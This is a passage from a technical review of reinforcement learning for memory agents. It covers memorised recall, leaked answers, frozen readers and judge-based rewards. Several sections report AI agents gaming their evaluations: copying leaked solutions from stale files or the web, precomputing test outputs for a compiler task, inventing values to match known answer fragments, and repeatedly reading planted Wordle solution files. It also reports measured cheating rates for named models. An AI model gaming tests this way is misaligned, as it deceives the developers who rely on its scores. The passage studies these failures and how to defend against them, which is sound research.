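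Their other example has a similar weakness. The question asks which other writers worked with the singer Ellie Goulding on her third album, *Delirium*. The text lists the writers of two songs from the album, but the gold answer names only those of "On My Mind". Trained models gave that answer, while untrained ones tended to add writers from the other song. The trained models may have learned to give the short answers typical of HotpotQA, which would be a form of overfitting. But the example is not evidence of recall, because the names were in the text.

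### Does MemAgent collapse on a second dataset?

Zhang and colleagues also claim that MemAgent's performance "collapses" on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a question set it had not trained on, but their own results contradict this. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between an answer and the gold answer.

| System | 28,000 tokens | 896,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MemAgent before training | 60.51 | 49.65 |
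| MemAgent after training | 60.92 | 58.41 |
| ConvMem | 72.30 | 59.06 |

The trained MemAgent lost 2.5 points as the text grew, while the untrained version lost 10.9 and ConvMem lost 13.2. ConvMem's clear lead on short texts had almost disappeared by 896,000 tokens.

However, training helped less on the new questions. Zhang and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it contained the gold answer or was contained in it. By that measure, the trained MemAgent's advantage over the untrained one on HotpotQA was 11.7 points at 28,000 tokens and 14.1 at 896,000. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it was −0.8 and 6.8 points at the same lengths. Part of what the agent learned therefore seems specific to HotpotQA. That part could be memorised answers, but it could equally be familiarity with how HotpotQA's questions are phrased or what form its answers take.

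Yu and colleagues found no such weakness in their own tests on shorter texts. Their seven-billion-parameter agent answered 74.0% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the original model. The gain on HotpotQA was smaller, from 59.0% to 69.5%. However, the original model read the text directly, so these gains combine the effects of training and note-taking.

Switching datasets can expose memorised test items, because the new questions have different gold answers. But it doesn't rule out recall of general knowledge, because 2WikiMultiHopQA is also based on Wikipedia, and a model that knows Wikipedia well would do well on both datasets.

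### Tests that separate notes from recall

Four tests would show more directly where an agent's answers come from:

| Test | Result if the notes supply the answers | Result if the weights supply them |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book score before and after training | Stays low | High from the start, or rises |
| Blank memory when answering | Accuracy falls to about the closed-book score | Accuracy stays high |
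| Notes from another document | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays high |
| Document with altered facts | Answer matches the altered document | Answer matches the original fact |

The closed-book score measures what the agent could recall, but not whether it relies on recall when it has notes. If the score rose from 5% to 20% during training, recall could account for up to 15 points of any improvement, but the agent might still have taken those answers from the document.

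In the blank-memory test, the agent reads the document as usual, and the experimenter empties its notes just before it answers. The fall in accuracy measures how much the notes contributed. The test can overestimate that contribution, because an agent trained to answer from notes may respond that it has no information even when its weights contain the answer. Giving the agent notes from another document avoids the problem of empty notes, but plausible wrong names in them might mislead it. Running both tests would help separate these effects.

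Altering facts in the text provides the clearest evidence, because the text and the weights then give different answers. For the *Big Stone Gap* question, an experimenter could change Trigiani's location to Brooklyn Heights throughout the text. An agent that still answers "Greenwich Village" is relying on its weights. If it recorded Brooklyn Heights in its notes, it ignored them when answering. If it recorded Greenwich Village, it wrote its own recollection into memory while reading. In the Yilmaz case, replacing both forms of his name with an invented one would have shown whether MemAgent took its answer from the text or from its weights.

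None of these tests distinguishes general knowledge from memorised test items. To tell them apart, an experimenter could write new closed-book questions about the same facts. A model with general knowledge should answer them about as well as the originals, while one that has memorised the test items should do noticeably worse.

Zhang and colleagues did not run any of the four tests, and Yu and colleagues used closed-book questions only to select their data. Luo and colleagues ran the nearest equivalent on a trained agent. They emptied and swapped the memory files of CAMG-RL's agent and showed that it uses its notes. But the agent could still inspect its unfinished work and repeat lost steps, so its remaining success doesn't measure recall from its weights.

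The gain in InfoMem's reward compares the agent's note with an empty one, but this does not work as a blank-memory test. The empty-note value is the same for every attempt at a question, so it cancels out when training compares each attempt with the group average. A question whose answer the model already knows can therefore still produce a full-sized bonus, based on the small differences that remain between the notes.

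Developers could use altered facts in training as well as testing. If they reward only the answer in the altered document, a recalled answer gets no reward, and *k* is close to zero even for facts the model has memorised well. Developers could then keep many of the questions that a filter would discard. However, they would have to change every mention of a fact consistently, which is hard in a long text. They would also be training the model to favour a document over its memorised knowledge, which is useful for a memory agent but could be harmful when the document is wrong.

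## Answers that leak from the question, the scoring or the environment

A leaked answer appears somewhere in the episode, while a memorised one is already in the model's weights. Suppose an agent answers "Greenwich Village" without having kept any useful notes. If it learned the fact in training, it will probably give the same answer in a closed-book test. If it read the answer in a stray file, it will probably fail that test because the file isn't there. Developers can fix the leak by deleting the file, but they can't easily remove a memorised fact from the weights.

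*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) uses "leak" more broadly, to include what a model remembers from pretraining. In one of its environments, agents that bet on cricket matches won 61.8% of their bets, compared with 57.5% for a well-calibrated market, which the paper considers consistent with hindsight from pretraining. Such hindsight is recalled from the model's weights, so cleaning up the betting environment would not remove it.

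### When the writer sees the question early

A writer that already has the question can work on the answer while it reads, so its memory can turn into a draft answer. A few questions contain the answer, such as one asking whether Lev Yilmaz or Pamela B. Green was known for animation. A writer that picks one name at random after the first chunk and never revises it will be right about half the time, and the training update would reinforce the notes from those attempts.

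A writer that sees the question usually learns only what to look for, but this helps a great deal. *Learning to Remember* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) tested MemAgent with and without the question in view while it read. The paper comes from a different team than SumOne, MemCoRe and ConvMem. A judge scored the answers on 13 test sets, and the table gives the results in percent.

| Test sets | Question known while reading | Question hidden until the end |
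|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 51.6 | 11.7 |
| LongMemEval | 55.4 | 7.6 |
| Average of all seven factual sets | 59.9 | 17.7 |
| Average of six sets on classifying from examples | 34.7 | 43.4 |
| Average of all 13 sets | 48.3 | 29.6 |

On factual questions, hiding the question lowered the score by 42 points. Some of that drop may have occurred because MemAgent's original training always included the question. On classification, the version without the question did better on five of the six sets. The likely reason is that a writer that sees the item to classify keeps only the examples that resemble it, while a writer that doesn't see it tries to record what distinguishes the categories.

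A test can fairly show an agent the question before it writes its memory if the agent would also have the question then in real use. Someone who uploads a long contract and asks about its termination clause supplies the question first, and the agent should use it. The same is true for an agent asked to repair a program or research a topic. But an assistant that takes notes for months before its user asks anything doesn't have the question, so a test that reveals it measures an easier task. MemAgent's 59.9 is a fair result for the contract reader but not for the assistant. Even for the contract reader, a memory reduced to a draft answer doesn't help with a follow-up question.

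Zhang and colleagues train their own system, UMA, to write a memory before any question arrives and then use it for several. For each text, the model makes 16 attempts at writing a memory and answers the same set of questions from each one. Every stretch of writing in an attempt is then scored as follows:

memory reward = average score on all the questions + 0.5 × share of valid tool calls

With ten questions, a memory that contains only the answer to one earns 0.1 from the first term. The writer does much better by keeping facts that help with many questions. UMA averaged 75.9% on the 13 test sets, but it can search the original text when it answers. Without that access, it scored 57.7%, so the memory alone does not explain its lead.

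A memory writer that never sees the wording of the questions can still learn what kinds of questions to expect. Zhang and colleagues also built Ledger-QA, a test that requires the agent to track spending across many conversations. A program generates its questions from eight categories, so a writer trained on them could learn to keep only the figures those categories require. Such a narrow memory is sensible only if users will ask the same kinds of questions.

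### When the scoring gives away the answer

The program that computes the reward needs the gold answer, as InfoMem's does, but the agent must not receive it. The answer can leak when the scoring program sends something back to the agent.

Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter model that works as a group of up to nine agents with shared files. They used 147 environments covering software, science, finance and other fields, and examined the records of between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days. They found that 60 of the environments returned some form of the reference answer to the model, most often in the feedback, in data attached to a tool's result, or in error messages meant to help the agent try again.

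"Some form of the reference" covers gold answers, grading criteria and the names of hidden tests, so not every leak gave away a complete answer. The figure of 60 out of 147 counts environments that leaked, not attempts in which an agent exploited a leak. That is still a lot for environments the developers had audited before training. They fixed the leaks by making the environments return only whether the answer was correct, the score, and counts.

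A score alone can reveal the answer if the agent can try again. With four possible answers, three rejections identify the right one. Zarov and colleagues changed 48 environments so that a second submission is not graded. An agent can also exploit part of an answer. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that knew the first six characters of the correct answer, a long code. The agent used an invented value in its calculation that made the result begin with those characters.

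For memory agents, whether a returned gold answer leaks depends mostly on when it arrives. MemAgent receives its score after its final answer, so a gold answer returned with the score comes too late to help in that episode. It could help an agent that gets a second try or answers several related questions in a row. The agent could also memorise it if it entered the text used for a later training update. In tasks that teach classification by example, the agent is supposed to remember the correct labels, so returning them is part of the task, provided that the same items don't come up again for scoring.

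### Stored results and published solutions

Agents that can open files or search the web may find the expected answer instead of working it out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case from a system that automatically rewrites the prompts of agents, mostly for reviewing contracts. In early evaluation runs, the agents' workspace still contained files from previous evaluations, including the expected answers. The agents found and copied these answers, scoring 47 out of 47. In an emptied workspace without tools, the score was 32 out of 47 (68.1%). Runs with this shortcut scored 100% on all six sets of test cases, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

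The clean runs also removed the agents' tools, which may explain some of the difference. But one of the 47 cases leaves little doubt that the agents copied answers. Its expected answer mistakenly treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation of company policy. The agents gave the same answer, which no honest reading of the contract would produce.

Wahi's system changed prompts, not weights, but in reinforcement learning the same behaviour also affects the weight updates. *Maco-RL* reports that in one early training run on CodeWorld, a set of programming tasks, agents copied exposed reference code in 12.33% of all attempts but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The second figure matters more because training reinforces rewarded attempts.

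Coding tasks are particularly prone to leaked answers because developers often build them from real projects whose later versions contain the solution. Zarov and colleagues found the solution still present in 519 of the 2,698 tasks in the MiMo coding environment, an open collection. The collection presumably comes from the developers of *MiMo-V2.6*, whose report describes extensive cleaning. The published tasks may not have gone through all of that cleaning, but the case is a reason to check any environment again before training on it.

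Agents may still find a solution elsewhere after it is removed from one place. In another collection, OpenSWE, Zarov and colleagues deleted the project history that contained the fixes, but in 24 of the 66 sessions they then audited, the agents retrieved the code or the fix from the web. Those 24 sessions scored 0.58 on average and the others 0.05, so the 24 accounted for about 87% of the total reward. If all 66 had been attempts at one task, the group mean would have been 0.24, giving the 24 sessions an average advantage of +0.34 and the others −0.19. The update would then mainly have trained the model to look for published fixes.

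### What carries over to memory agents

Most of this evidence comes from coding agents. The Avalon-M1 audit covers environments from more fields, and Wahi's agents mostly reviewed contracts, but none of these sources measures leakage in an agent trained to keep notes on a long text. The percentages shouldn't be applied to memory agents, because a novel or a year of conversation has no later version that contains the answer.

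If an agent with useless notes finds a leaked answer with probability *k*, the training signal for taking good notes weakens as much as it would if the agent recalled the answer with probability *k*. Training also reinforces the steps that led to the leak, so *k* can rise over time.

How easily an agent can find a leak depends on what it has access to:

| Memory agent | Question known while writing | Where an answer could leak |
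|---|---|---|
| MemAgent, with one overwritten note | Yes | Only through a mistake in the text it receives |
| Mem-α, with a memory bank | No | Through such a mistake, or a bank left over from an earlier attempt |
| Folding agents that search | Yes, as in real use | In search results |
| CAMG-RL, with ordinary files | Yes, as in real use | In files and, for software repairs, in the project itself |

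MemAgent has no tools, so it can't look up answers. A search agent, however, could come across a page that reprints the benchmark's questions and answers. Taking a fact from that page is a leak even if the agent's task is to find facts on the web, for which an encyclopedia is a legitimate source. If the task is to remember a document the agent has been given, getting the answer from an encyclopedia is also a leak.

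CAMG-RL's agent is the most exposed because it repairs software, so the evidence from coding tasks applies directly, and because its file-based memory resembles the workspace in Wahi's runs. Group-relative training adds another risk, since one attempt can read what another has worked out if the memory isn't emptied between attempts at the same task. Mem-α prevents this by starting with an empty memory. These risks are inferred from how the systems work, and their developers do not report any such leak.

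### When memory preserves access to a leak

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent remembers earlier tasks. They had language models play the word-guessing game Wordle and hid the solution in a file the models could find. Because they had planted the file, a program could detect every time a model read it. Each run had ten games, and the model kept its memory of all the earlier ones.

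Three of the five models studied read the file in this setting, and Roth and colleagues ran each of these three 20 times. The models often played several games before first using the file, but once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call this "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that a model that has found the solution file remembers that it exists. Runs also differ in how inclined the model is to cheat, and a run in which it has cheated once is more likely to be one in which it is inclined to cheat. Clearing the memory between games in some runs would help to separate these explanations.

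This suggests a problem for memory agents, although it is not evidence about reinforcement learning, because the models' weights did not change during the games. A note about where to find the answers is short and very useful, so both an outcome reward and a length penalty would favour keeping it. In context folding, a copied answer can stay in the summary after the steps that led to it are gone, so later steps could use it without any indication of where it came from.

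Roth and colleagues also found that most models cheated more often when the games were harder. If this holds for memory tasks, models would be most likely to exploit leaks on long, difficult texts, where they most need good notes. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, so instructions can't replace removing the answers.

### Isolating the scoring and cleaning the environment

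Zarov and colleagues assume that agents will use anything they can reach. The agents can change almost any file in their workspace, so the gold answers stay on a separate server, and hidden tests enter the workspace only when an agent submits its work. A memory agent needs a similar separation. One program would hold the questions and gold answers, release each question when the task allows it, and return only the score.

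Developers can easily move the gold answers because they know where they are, but copies elsewhere in the environment are harder to find. MiMo-V2.6's developers removed leftover files and later project history, and cut off network access. They then had a "hack agent" search the cleaned environments for remaining leaks. It found many, so they removed those and repeated the search until the agent found no working exploit in any environment.

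Search agents need network access, and many coding tasks need to download software. For such cases, Zarov and colleagues use rules that allow some addresses and block others. The rules have to fit each task, because a site that supplies a necessary package may also supply the finished solution.

Luo and colleagues show that rerunning the original exploit is not enough to test a fix, because an agent may reach the same content another way. In one coding task, they blocked the path an agent had used to reach protected content. The old exploit then failed, but one of seven new attempts read a copy stored elsewhere. After they removed the copy, no further attempt reached the content, and one solved the task honestly. In another task, three models had each copied a description of an industrial robot from a different place on the web, so blocking the individual pages would not have helped. With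 all outside access blocked, only one of the three models solved the task, in one of three attempts.

Those repairs cover just two tasks, and a few clean attempts don't prove that no leaks remain. The repairs do show why a repaired task needs testing with new attempts, including a check that it can still be solved honestly.

New test material protects against leaked answers better than searching for copies does. In one of the Avalon-M1 environments, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One agent instead used an existing compiler to prepare a table of correct outputs for the public test programs. It scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. Renaming parts of the test programs didn't help, because the table still matched all 518 altered versions. Zarov and colleagues conclude that the complete fix is to generate new programs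 for every test. For a memory agent, changing the facts in a document would guard against both leaks and recall, because no old file or web page would contain the new answer.

### Auditing successful attempts

Some leaks become apparent only when an agent uses them, so developers also need to check how attempts succeeded. In MiMo-V2.6's training, another model compares the attempts at a coding task and looks for evidence that any relied on a leaked answer. If it confirms that an attempt did, that attempt's reward becomes 0 before the group mean is calculated.

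Suppose one of four attempts succeeds honestly, one copies a leaked solution, and two fail. Without the audit, the mean reward is 0.5, and the honest and copied attempts each have an advantage of +0.5. With the audit, the copied attempt receives zero reward and the mean falls to 0.25. The honest attempt then has an advantage of +0.75 and the copied one −0.25, so training discourages copying instead of reinforcing it.

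In MiMo-V2.6's final training runs, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts. This is much lower than in Maco-RL's early run, although the tasks and detection methods differ. The figure leaves out any cheating that the auditing model missed. Each training step includes about 25,000 attempts, so even a 1% rate would mean 250 attempts with confirmed cheating per step.

Luo and colleagues applied a similar check to published benchmarks. They call a success an unearned pass if the scoring program accepts it even though the agent hasn't properly solved the intended task. Some unearned passes are honest mistakes that a weak test fails to catch. The judging models count one as a violation only if there is evidence that the agent took a specific shortcut, did so intentionally, and changed the score or meant to.

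They examined 3,810 successful attempts, mostly at coding and other computer tasks. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, they found violations on 24% of the tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed and 73% of those that the later Claude Fable 5 passed. The rate fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

Newer models may be less inclined to cheat, but the comparison can't establish this, partly because the project history and the network were not equally accessible in all the tests. The calculation also leaves out failed tasks, which may include those a model fails because it stopped cheating. This effect was small for Anthropic's models. On the 36 tasks that both Fable versions passed, Luo and colleagues found violations on 24 for the older model and 4 for the newer one.

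The judging models also make mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts themselves and agreed on the exact category in 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs in all 31. But the eight they disagreed on were presumably the hardest, and for those there is no reliable label to check the automated verdict against.

An auditor could trace each fact in a memory agent's notes to the passage it came from. If the text doesn't support a correct answer, the agent guessed it, recalled it from training or got it from a leak. With context folding, the auditor would need the complete history.

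Wahi suggests an easier warning sign, based on the mistaken contract case. Every test would include one question that no honest agent can get right. For a memory agent, the gold answer could be an invented name that appears nowhere in the text. An agent that gives this name has almost certainly seen the answer key. This wouldn't catch an agent that finds the true answers on the web, since it would get the planted question wrong. The question also belongs only in tests, because rewarding the invented name in training would teach the agent to look for the answer key.

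## Training the writer against a frozen reader

A memory agent can score higher without keeping better notes, even when nothing leaks and the model recalls nothing from its weights, because its reader may have improved. In MemAgent, one model writes the notes and answers from them, and every update changes how it does both. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, the model may be taking better notes, or it may have learned to find answers in notes as poor as before. This attribution problem matters when a developer wants to keep the notes but replace the answering model with a newer one.

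Memory-R1 gives an idea of how much can depend on the reader. It trains a memory manager, which is the writer, and an answer agent, which receives 60 retrieved entries, picks out the relevant ones and answers. Yan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B in both roles on LoCoMo:

| Roles trained | Word overlap with the gold answer (F1) | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.7 | 47.8% |
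| Manager | 33.1 | 59.9% |
| Manager and answer agent | 45.0 | 62.7% |

The paper does not explicitly say that the middle row uses an untrained answer agent, but the row's low F1 suggests it does. The paper's text also swaps F1 with another measure of word overlap, so the F1 figures here follow the labels in the paper's main results.

Training the manager produced about four fifths of the total gain as measured by the judge, but only about a third of the gain in F1. A likely reason is that the answer agent is rewarded only for exact matches, which teaches it to answer briefly and in the wording of the gold answers. This raises word overlap more than the number of correct answers. Anyone who saw only the total F1 gain of 18 points could easily overestimate how much the notes had improved.

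### Which model learns, and when

Memory-R1 trains its memory manager while the answer agent stays frozen. After each of the manager's operations, the answer agent answers a question from the resulting memory bank, and the manager receives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The manager then stays fixed while the answer agent learns from the banks the manager has written. Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, criticize Memory-R1 for confounding the manager's effect with that of an answer agent that also learns. This criticism applies to the finished system's score, but not to the reward that trains the manager.

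Yan and colleagues separated the roles mainly to keep training stable. They describe the phases as alternating, which would let the two models adapt to each other over several rounds. In the manager's training data, GPT-4o-mini builds the memory bank from the preceding conversation. This setup makes it easier to assign credit to a single operation, but gives the manager little practice working with its own earlier mistakes.

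Mem-α, by Wang and colleagues, trains only the writer. It uses a fixed keyword search and a frozen reader, Qwen3-32B, which is eight times the size of the writer. Training raised the average score from 0.389 to 0.642. The same search and reader handled the notes written before and after training, so the difference comes from the notes.

A fixed reader also makes it possible to compare writers. With the same memory structure, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.517 without training. On BookSum's book chapters, however, it did better than the trained writer, scoring 0.246 with 1,500 tokens of notes against 0.187 with 2,200.

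### Hy-Memory's reward, step by step

Hy-Memory-30B-A3B, developed at Tencent, is a writer for several existing memory systems. It trains inside Mem0, MemOS and Tencent's own Hy-Memory, each of which has its own prompts, storage format and search. The model first learns to operate these systems from a larger model, which scores the smaller one's output token by token. Reinforcement learning then takes it through long conversations in windows of up to five chunks, with about ten exchanges in each chunk:

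1. The system makes eight copies of the current memory bank, and the writer makes eight attempts at the window, each in its own copy.
2. After an attempt has processed the whole window, the system searches its bank for entries relevant to each of a set of prepared questions. A frozen model answers from those entries.
3. A frozen judge compares the answers with reference answers and a grading scheme that allows partial credit. The answering model never sees the references, and the judge never sees the retrieved entries.
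4. A program computes a score for each chunk and compares it with the scores for the same chunk in the other attempts.
5. The bank with the highest total score becomes the starting point for the next window, and the system discards the other seven.

Giving each attempt its own copy of the memory bank keeps it from earning a reward with entries that another attempt wrote. Errors in handling the banks are easy to miss. Fei and colleagues describe one case in which a bank failed to carry over between windows but rewards were still nonzero, and another in which requests finished normally but were attached to the wrong attempt.

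The score for each chunk has three parts:

chunk score = question score + 2 × evidence score − 0.3 × growth penalty

The question score is the average result on up to three questions about facts from the chunk and at most one trap. A trap is a question about something that was not worth storing, such as generic encouragement from the assistant, and the correct answer is that the memory has no record of it. The evidence score measures how fully the answers to questions that span several chunks recover the facts that this chunk contributed.

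The growth penalty depends on how many tokens the bank gains relative to the length of the chunk. Each memory system has an allowance, below which growth is free, and an upper threshold, above which the full penalty applies. In between,

growth penalty = (e^(3*x*) − 1) / (e³ − 1)

where *x* rises from 0 at the allowance to 1 at the upper threshold.

Suppose the three ordinary questions score 1, 1 and 0.5, and the writer passes the trap. The question score is 3.5/4, or 0.875. If the evidence score is 0.6 and the bank's growth is halfway between the thresholds, the growth penalty is about 0.18 and the chunk score is 0.875 + 1.2 − 0.055 = 2.02.

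Credit can still go to the wrong write because the questions come only after the whole window. If the writer deletes a fact from chunk 2 while processing chunk 4, the reader fails the question about that fact and the score for chunk 2 drops. Training then discourages the correct note but does not penalize the deletion unless it also affects chunk 4's questions. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that recovering a fact does not prove which write was responsible. With a frozen reader, it is easier to score the whole bank than a single entry.

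The final tests changed only the writer in each memory system. The table gives the average over six benchmarks, in percent.

| Memory system | Base model | Trained writer | Claude Opus 5 as writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 40.2 | 54.0 | 53.4 |
| Hy-Memory | 50.4 | 60.6 | 60.5 |
| MemOS | 49.1 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| EverMemOS, not used in training | 51.0 | 56.9 | 54.0 |

The trained writer clearly improved on the base model in three of the four systems, including one it had not trained in. Its lead over Opus 5 is negligible in Hy-Memory and MemOS. These results are averages, and some individual benchmark scores fell, such as LongMemEval within EverMemOS, which went from 81% to 76%. Each test used a 20% sample of the benchmark, so a few questions could account for a difference of that size.

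Fei and colleagues report no ablations, leaving comparisons with and without the traps, the growth penalty and the chunk-by-chunk scoring for later work. They also give no separate result for the model after imitation and before reinforcement learning. The gains come from the writer, but these results don't show which part of its training produced them.

### A frozen reader outside the reward

*All-in-One Memory* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from Mem-α's, also keeps the answering model frozen but leaves it out of the reward. The agent, AiO-Mem, receives the question at the start and searches a store of past events. After each search it decides whether to add a note, and it stops when it has enough information. A separate reward model is given the gold answer and the supporting evidence, and scores every step from 1 to 100. It is instructed not to judge the final answer.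 The scores are averaged within each type of action and then across the types, so that many searches cannot outweigh one bad decision to stop.

This reward gives the writer an incentive to tailor its output to the reward model, but not to any particular answering model. The fixed answering model is useful mainly for comparing versions of the agent. On LoCoMo, the untrained version had an F1 of 55.8 and the trained one 61.0.

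Comparisons with other systems are less reliable, because Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned the reader on LoCoMo's training questions. A frozen reader allows a fair comparison between two writers only if both use it. Even the untrained AiO-Mem scored 12 points higher than Mem0, probably in part because of the fine-tuned reader.

### The argument for freezing

A score depends on the memory, the search program, the reader, the judge and the questions. If two attempts differ only in the memory, a consistent difference in their scores must come from the memory. This is the core of Fei and colleagues' argument, and it is true almost by definition. The difference has to be consistent because the same memory can get different scores when the reader or judge is partly random.

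Freezing the reader rules out better reading as an explanation for a higher score, but the writer can still raise the score without producing a better memory. For example, the memory may simply be longer, or it may contain a leaked answer.

Freezing the reader should also keep notes intelligible. Suppose a tight length limit leads a writer to shorten "Greenwich Village" to "GV", and later to drop the location label because the location is always on the third line. If the reader learns these conventions too, accuracy stays high and the reward doesn't discourage them, even though another reader, or a person checking the notes, could not follow the notes. A frozen reader cannot learn a new convention, so the writer has to use language that the reader already understands.

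The papers on Memory-R1, Mem-α, Hy-Memory and AiO-Mem report no such private notation. It would be more likely in MemAgent, where one model is trained as both writer and reader, but the notes that Yu and colleagues reprint are in ordinary English. The risk is therefore still hypothetical for these systems. Language models start out writing ordinary language, and MemAgent's mild penalty for drifting from the original model helps keep it that way. Mem-α and Hy-Memory train without such a penalty, so they depend more on the frozen reader to keep the notes readable.

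A frozen reader may understand abbreviations or odd phrasing that would confuse a different model. Experiments would have to test whether notes written for one reader work equally well for others.

### What the writer can still exploit

A frozen reader also doesn't change during training, so the writer can learn to exploit its weaknesses. If the reader tends to believe whichever entry sounds most certain, the writer can learn to sound certain. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, longer summaries moved a frozen model's predictions, and the LinkedIn writer learned to exploit this. Developers could guard against such behavior by rewarding each memory for its average score across several different readers. Hy-Memory's training varies the memory systems, which should at least make the writer less dependent on one search program, but Fei and colleagues do not report varying the reader.

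A weak reader creates the opposite difficulty, because it often fails even with good notes. If a reader answers correctly 90% of the time from good notes and 10% of the time from useless ones, good notes earn 0.8 more on average. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with page visits, the reader succeeded in only 46% of cases even with the full text. At that rate, good notes would earn only 0.36 more, and chance would more often hide the difference within a group of attempts.

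An unskilled reader can make two writers look more alike than they are. Memory-R1, by Yan and colleagues, provides some evidence for this. Training the reader raised the share of answers judged correct by 5.1 points when the writer was a Llama model and by 15.8 points when it was the stronger GPT-4o-mini. The gain from switching to the stronger writer was therefore 10.7 points larger for the trained reader than for the untrained one.

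Choosing a stronger reader helps with this, but it probably also knows more facts and guesses better from poor notes. Freezing the reader keeps its knowledge constant, so a rising score cannot come from the reader getting better at recalling answers. Developers also need to measure its closed-book score only once. But questions that the reader can answer from its weights still weaken the training signal, and the writer can still put facts from its own weights into its notes. Hy-Memory's questions are less prone to both problems than questions based on Wikipedia, because they ask for things like file paths and version numbers from particular conversations.

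Freezing the reader also doesn't stop the writer from hoarding text. As Mem-α's score rose during training, its average memory grew from 3,900 to 7,900 tokens. Because the reader was frozen, the new memories must have caused the gain, but some of it may have come from storing more text rather than choosing it better.

Hy-Memory's reward directly discourages hoarding, but only to a limited extent. The growth penalty can lower a chunk's score by at most 0.3. In a chunk with three questions and no trap, one more correct answer adds 0.33, so copying everything raises the score if it gains even one answer. A trap makes copying riskier, but with 8,599 traps for 57,616 chunks, at most 15% of chunks have one, and the share is about 3% for chunks from coding conversations. The writer cannot identify the chunks that contain a trap, so it may learn to leave out greetings and praise everywhere, but it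 could still store every fact, however minor. Fei and colleagues report accuracy but not the size of the finished banks, so it is unclear how selective the trained writer is.

### Changing the reader after training

An experimenter can test whether a writer has adapted to its reader by giving its notes to a different reader. Both readers answer from the untrained writer's notes and then from the trained writer's. The experimenter compares how much each reader's score improves, rather than the scores themselves, because the new reader may be better or worse at answering questions. Mem-α's training raised the score by 25 points with Qwen3-32B. If it raised the score by only 10 points with another reader, the other 15 would depend on the reader it trained with.

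None of the papers on Memory-R1, Mem-α, Hy-Memory or AiO-Mem reports this test. Yan and colleagues changed the manager but not the reader. Hy-Memory's result in EverMemOS shows that a writer's skill can carry over to an unfamiliar memory system, which makes transfer to an unfamiliar reader more plausible but does not demonstrate it.

The nearest case is Mem-α's comparison with MEM1, an earlier agent that normally answers from its own notes. Wang and colleagues had MEM1 write the notes and Qwen3-32B answer from them. The average score was 0.111, the lowest in the comparison. The unfamiliar reader might have contributed to this, but MEM1 had not trained on these tasks, and its notes averaged only 170 tokens, far too few for texts of about 11,000. To separate these causes, Wang and colleagues would also have needed MEM1's answers from the same notes, which would have required no further training.

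## Fixed judges and answer keys, and how they fail

A frozen reader turns a memory into an answer, but training also needs a rule for scoring that answer. Exact match gives 1 if the answer is identical to the gold answer, apart from details such as capital letters, and 0 otherwise. Substring match gives 1 if the gold answer appears anywhere in the response. A judge compares the two by meaning. Word overlap, usually measured as F1, gives partial credit:

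precision = shared words / words in the answer

recall = shared words / words in the gold answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Andrew, the user in Memory-R1's example, adopted a dog named Buddy and then a second dog named Scout. Suppose a question asks for the second dog's name, with "Scout" as the gold answer.

| Answer | Exact match | F1 | Substring match | A judge that makes no mistakes |
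|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The second dog Andrew adopted is called Scout | 0 | 0.22 | 1 | 1 |
| Buddy, Scout | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Buddy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the answer is one of two names and depends on their order, but the agent's memory contains only the names. Guessing one scores 0.5 on average under exact match or F1. Listing both scores 0.67 under F1 and 1 under substring match. F1 encourages an unsure agent to name a few candidates, and substring match encourages it to recite everything it has stored. Exact match rewards neither, but it also gives nothing for a correct answer written as a full sentence, so it rewards the agent for copying the style of the answer key.

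A judge can accept the sentence and reject the list. The judge's mistakes determine which shortcuts an agent can still take, and developers have to find those mistakes by experiment.

### Exact match and a judge as rewards

Yan and colleagues compared the two rewards by using PPO to train Memory-R1's answer agent, the reader in that system, once with exact match and once with a judge's verdict. BLEU-1 is another measure of word overlap, based mainly on precision.

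| Reward | F1 | BLEU-1 | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 41.1 | 32.9 | 57.5% |
| Judge's verdict | 33.7 | 23.4 | 63.6% |

Each agent scored best on the measure closest to its training reward. Yan and colleagues attribute the judge-trained agent's lower word overlap to its longer answers, and illustrate this with one question rather than average lengths. When asked whether John and James studied together, the agent trained on exact match answered "Yes". The agent trained on the judge's verdict used 22 words, adding that the two belonged to the same online programming group. If the gold answer is "Yes", the longer answer has a word-overlap F1 of 0.09.

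The paper reprints a prompt that instructs the answer agent to use fewer than five or six words. If this comparison used that prompt, training with the judge taught the agent to ignore the limit, presumably because the judge did not penalize length.

The six-point gain in answers judged correct may partly reflect the agent learning to produce answers this judge accepts, rather than more accurate ones, because the judge's verdict was both the reward and the test. When Yan and colleagues kept exact match and changed the training method to GRPO, 62.7% of answers were judged correct, almost as many as with the judge's verdict as the reward. A different judge, or human graders, would have to mark both sets of answers to settle the question.

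The judge is also told to be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". Read literally, this instruction would allow "Buddy" for "Scout". A sensible model probably wouldn't go that far, but the instruction is risky where facts change over time. *A-TMA* (Shi, Tang and Tung, 2026) gives the example of a former address, which is true of the past but wrong for a parcel sent today. The judge could accept the former address because it touches on the same topic as the current one.

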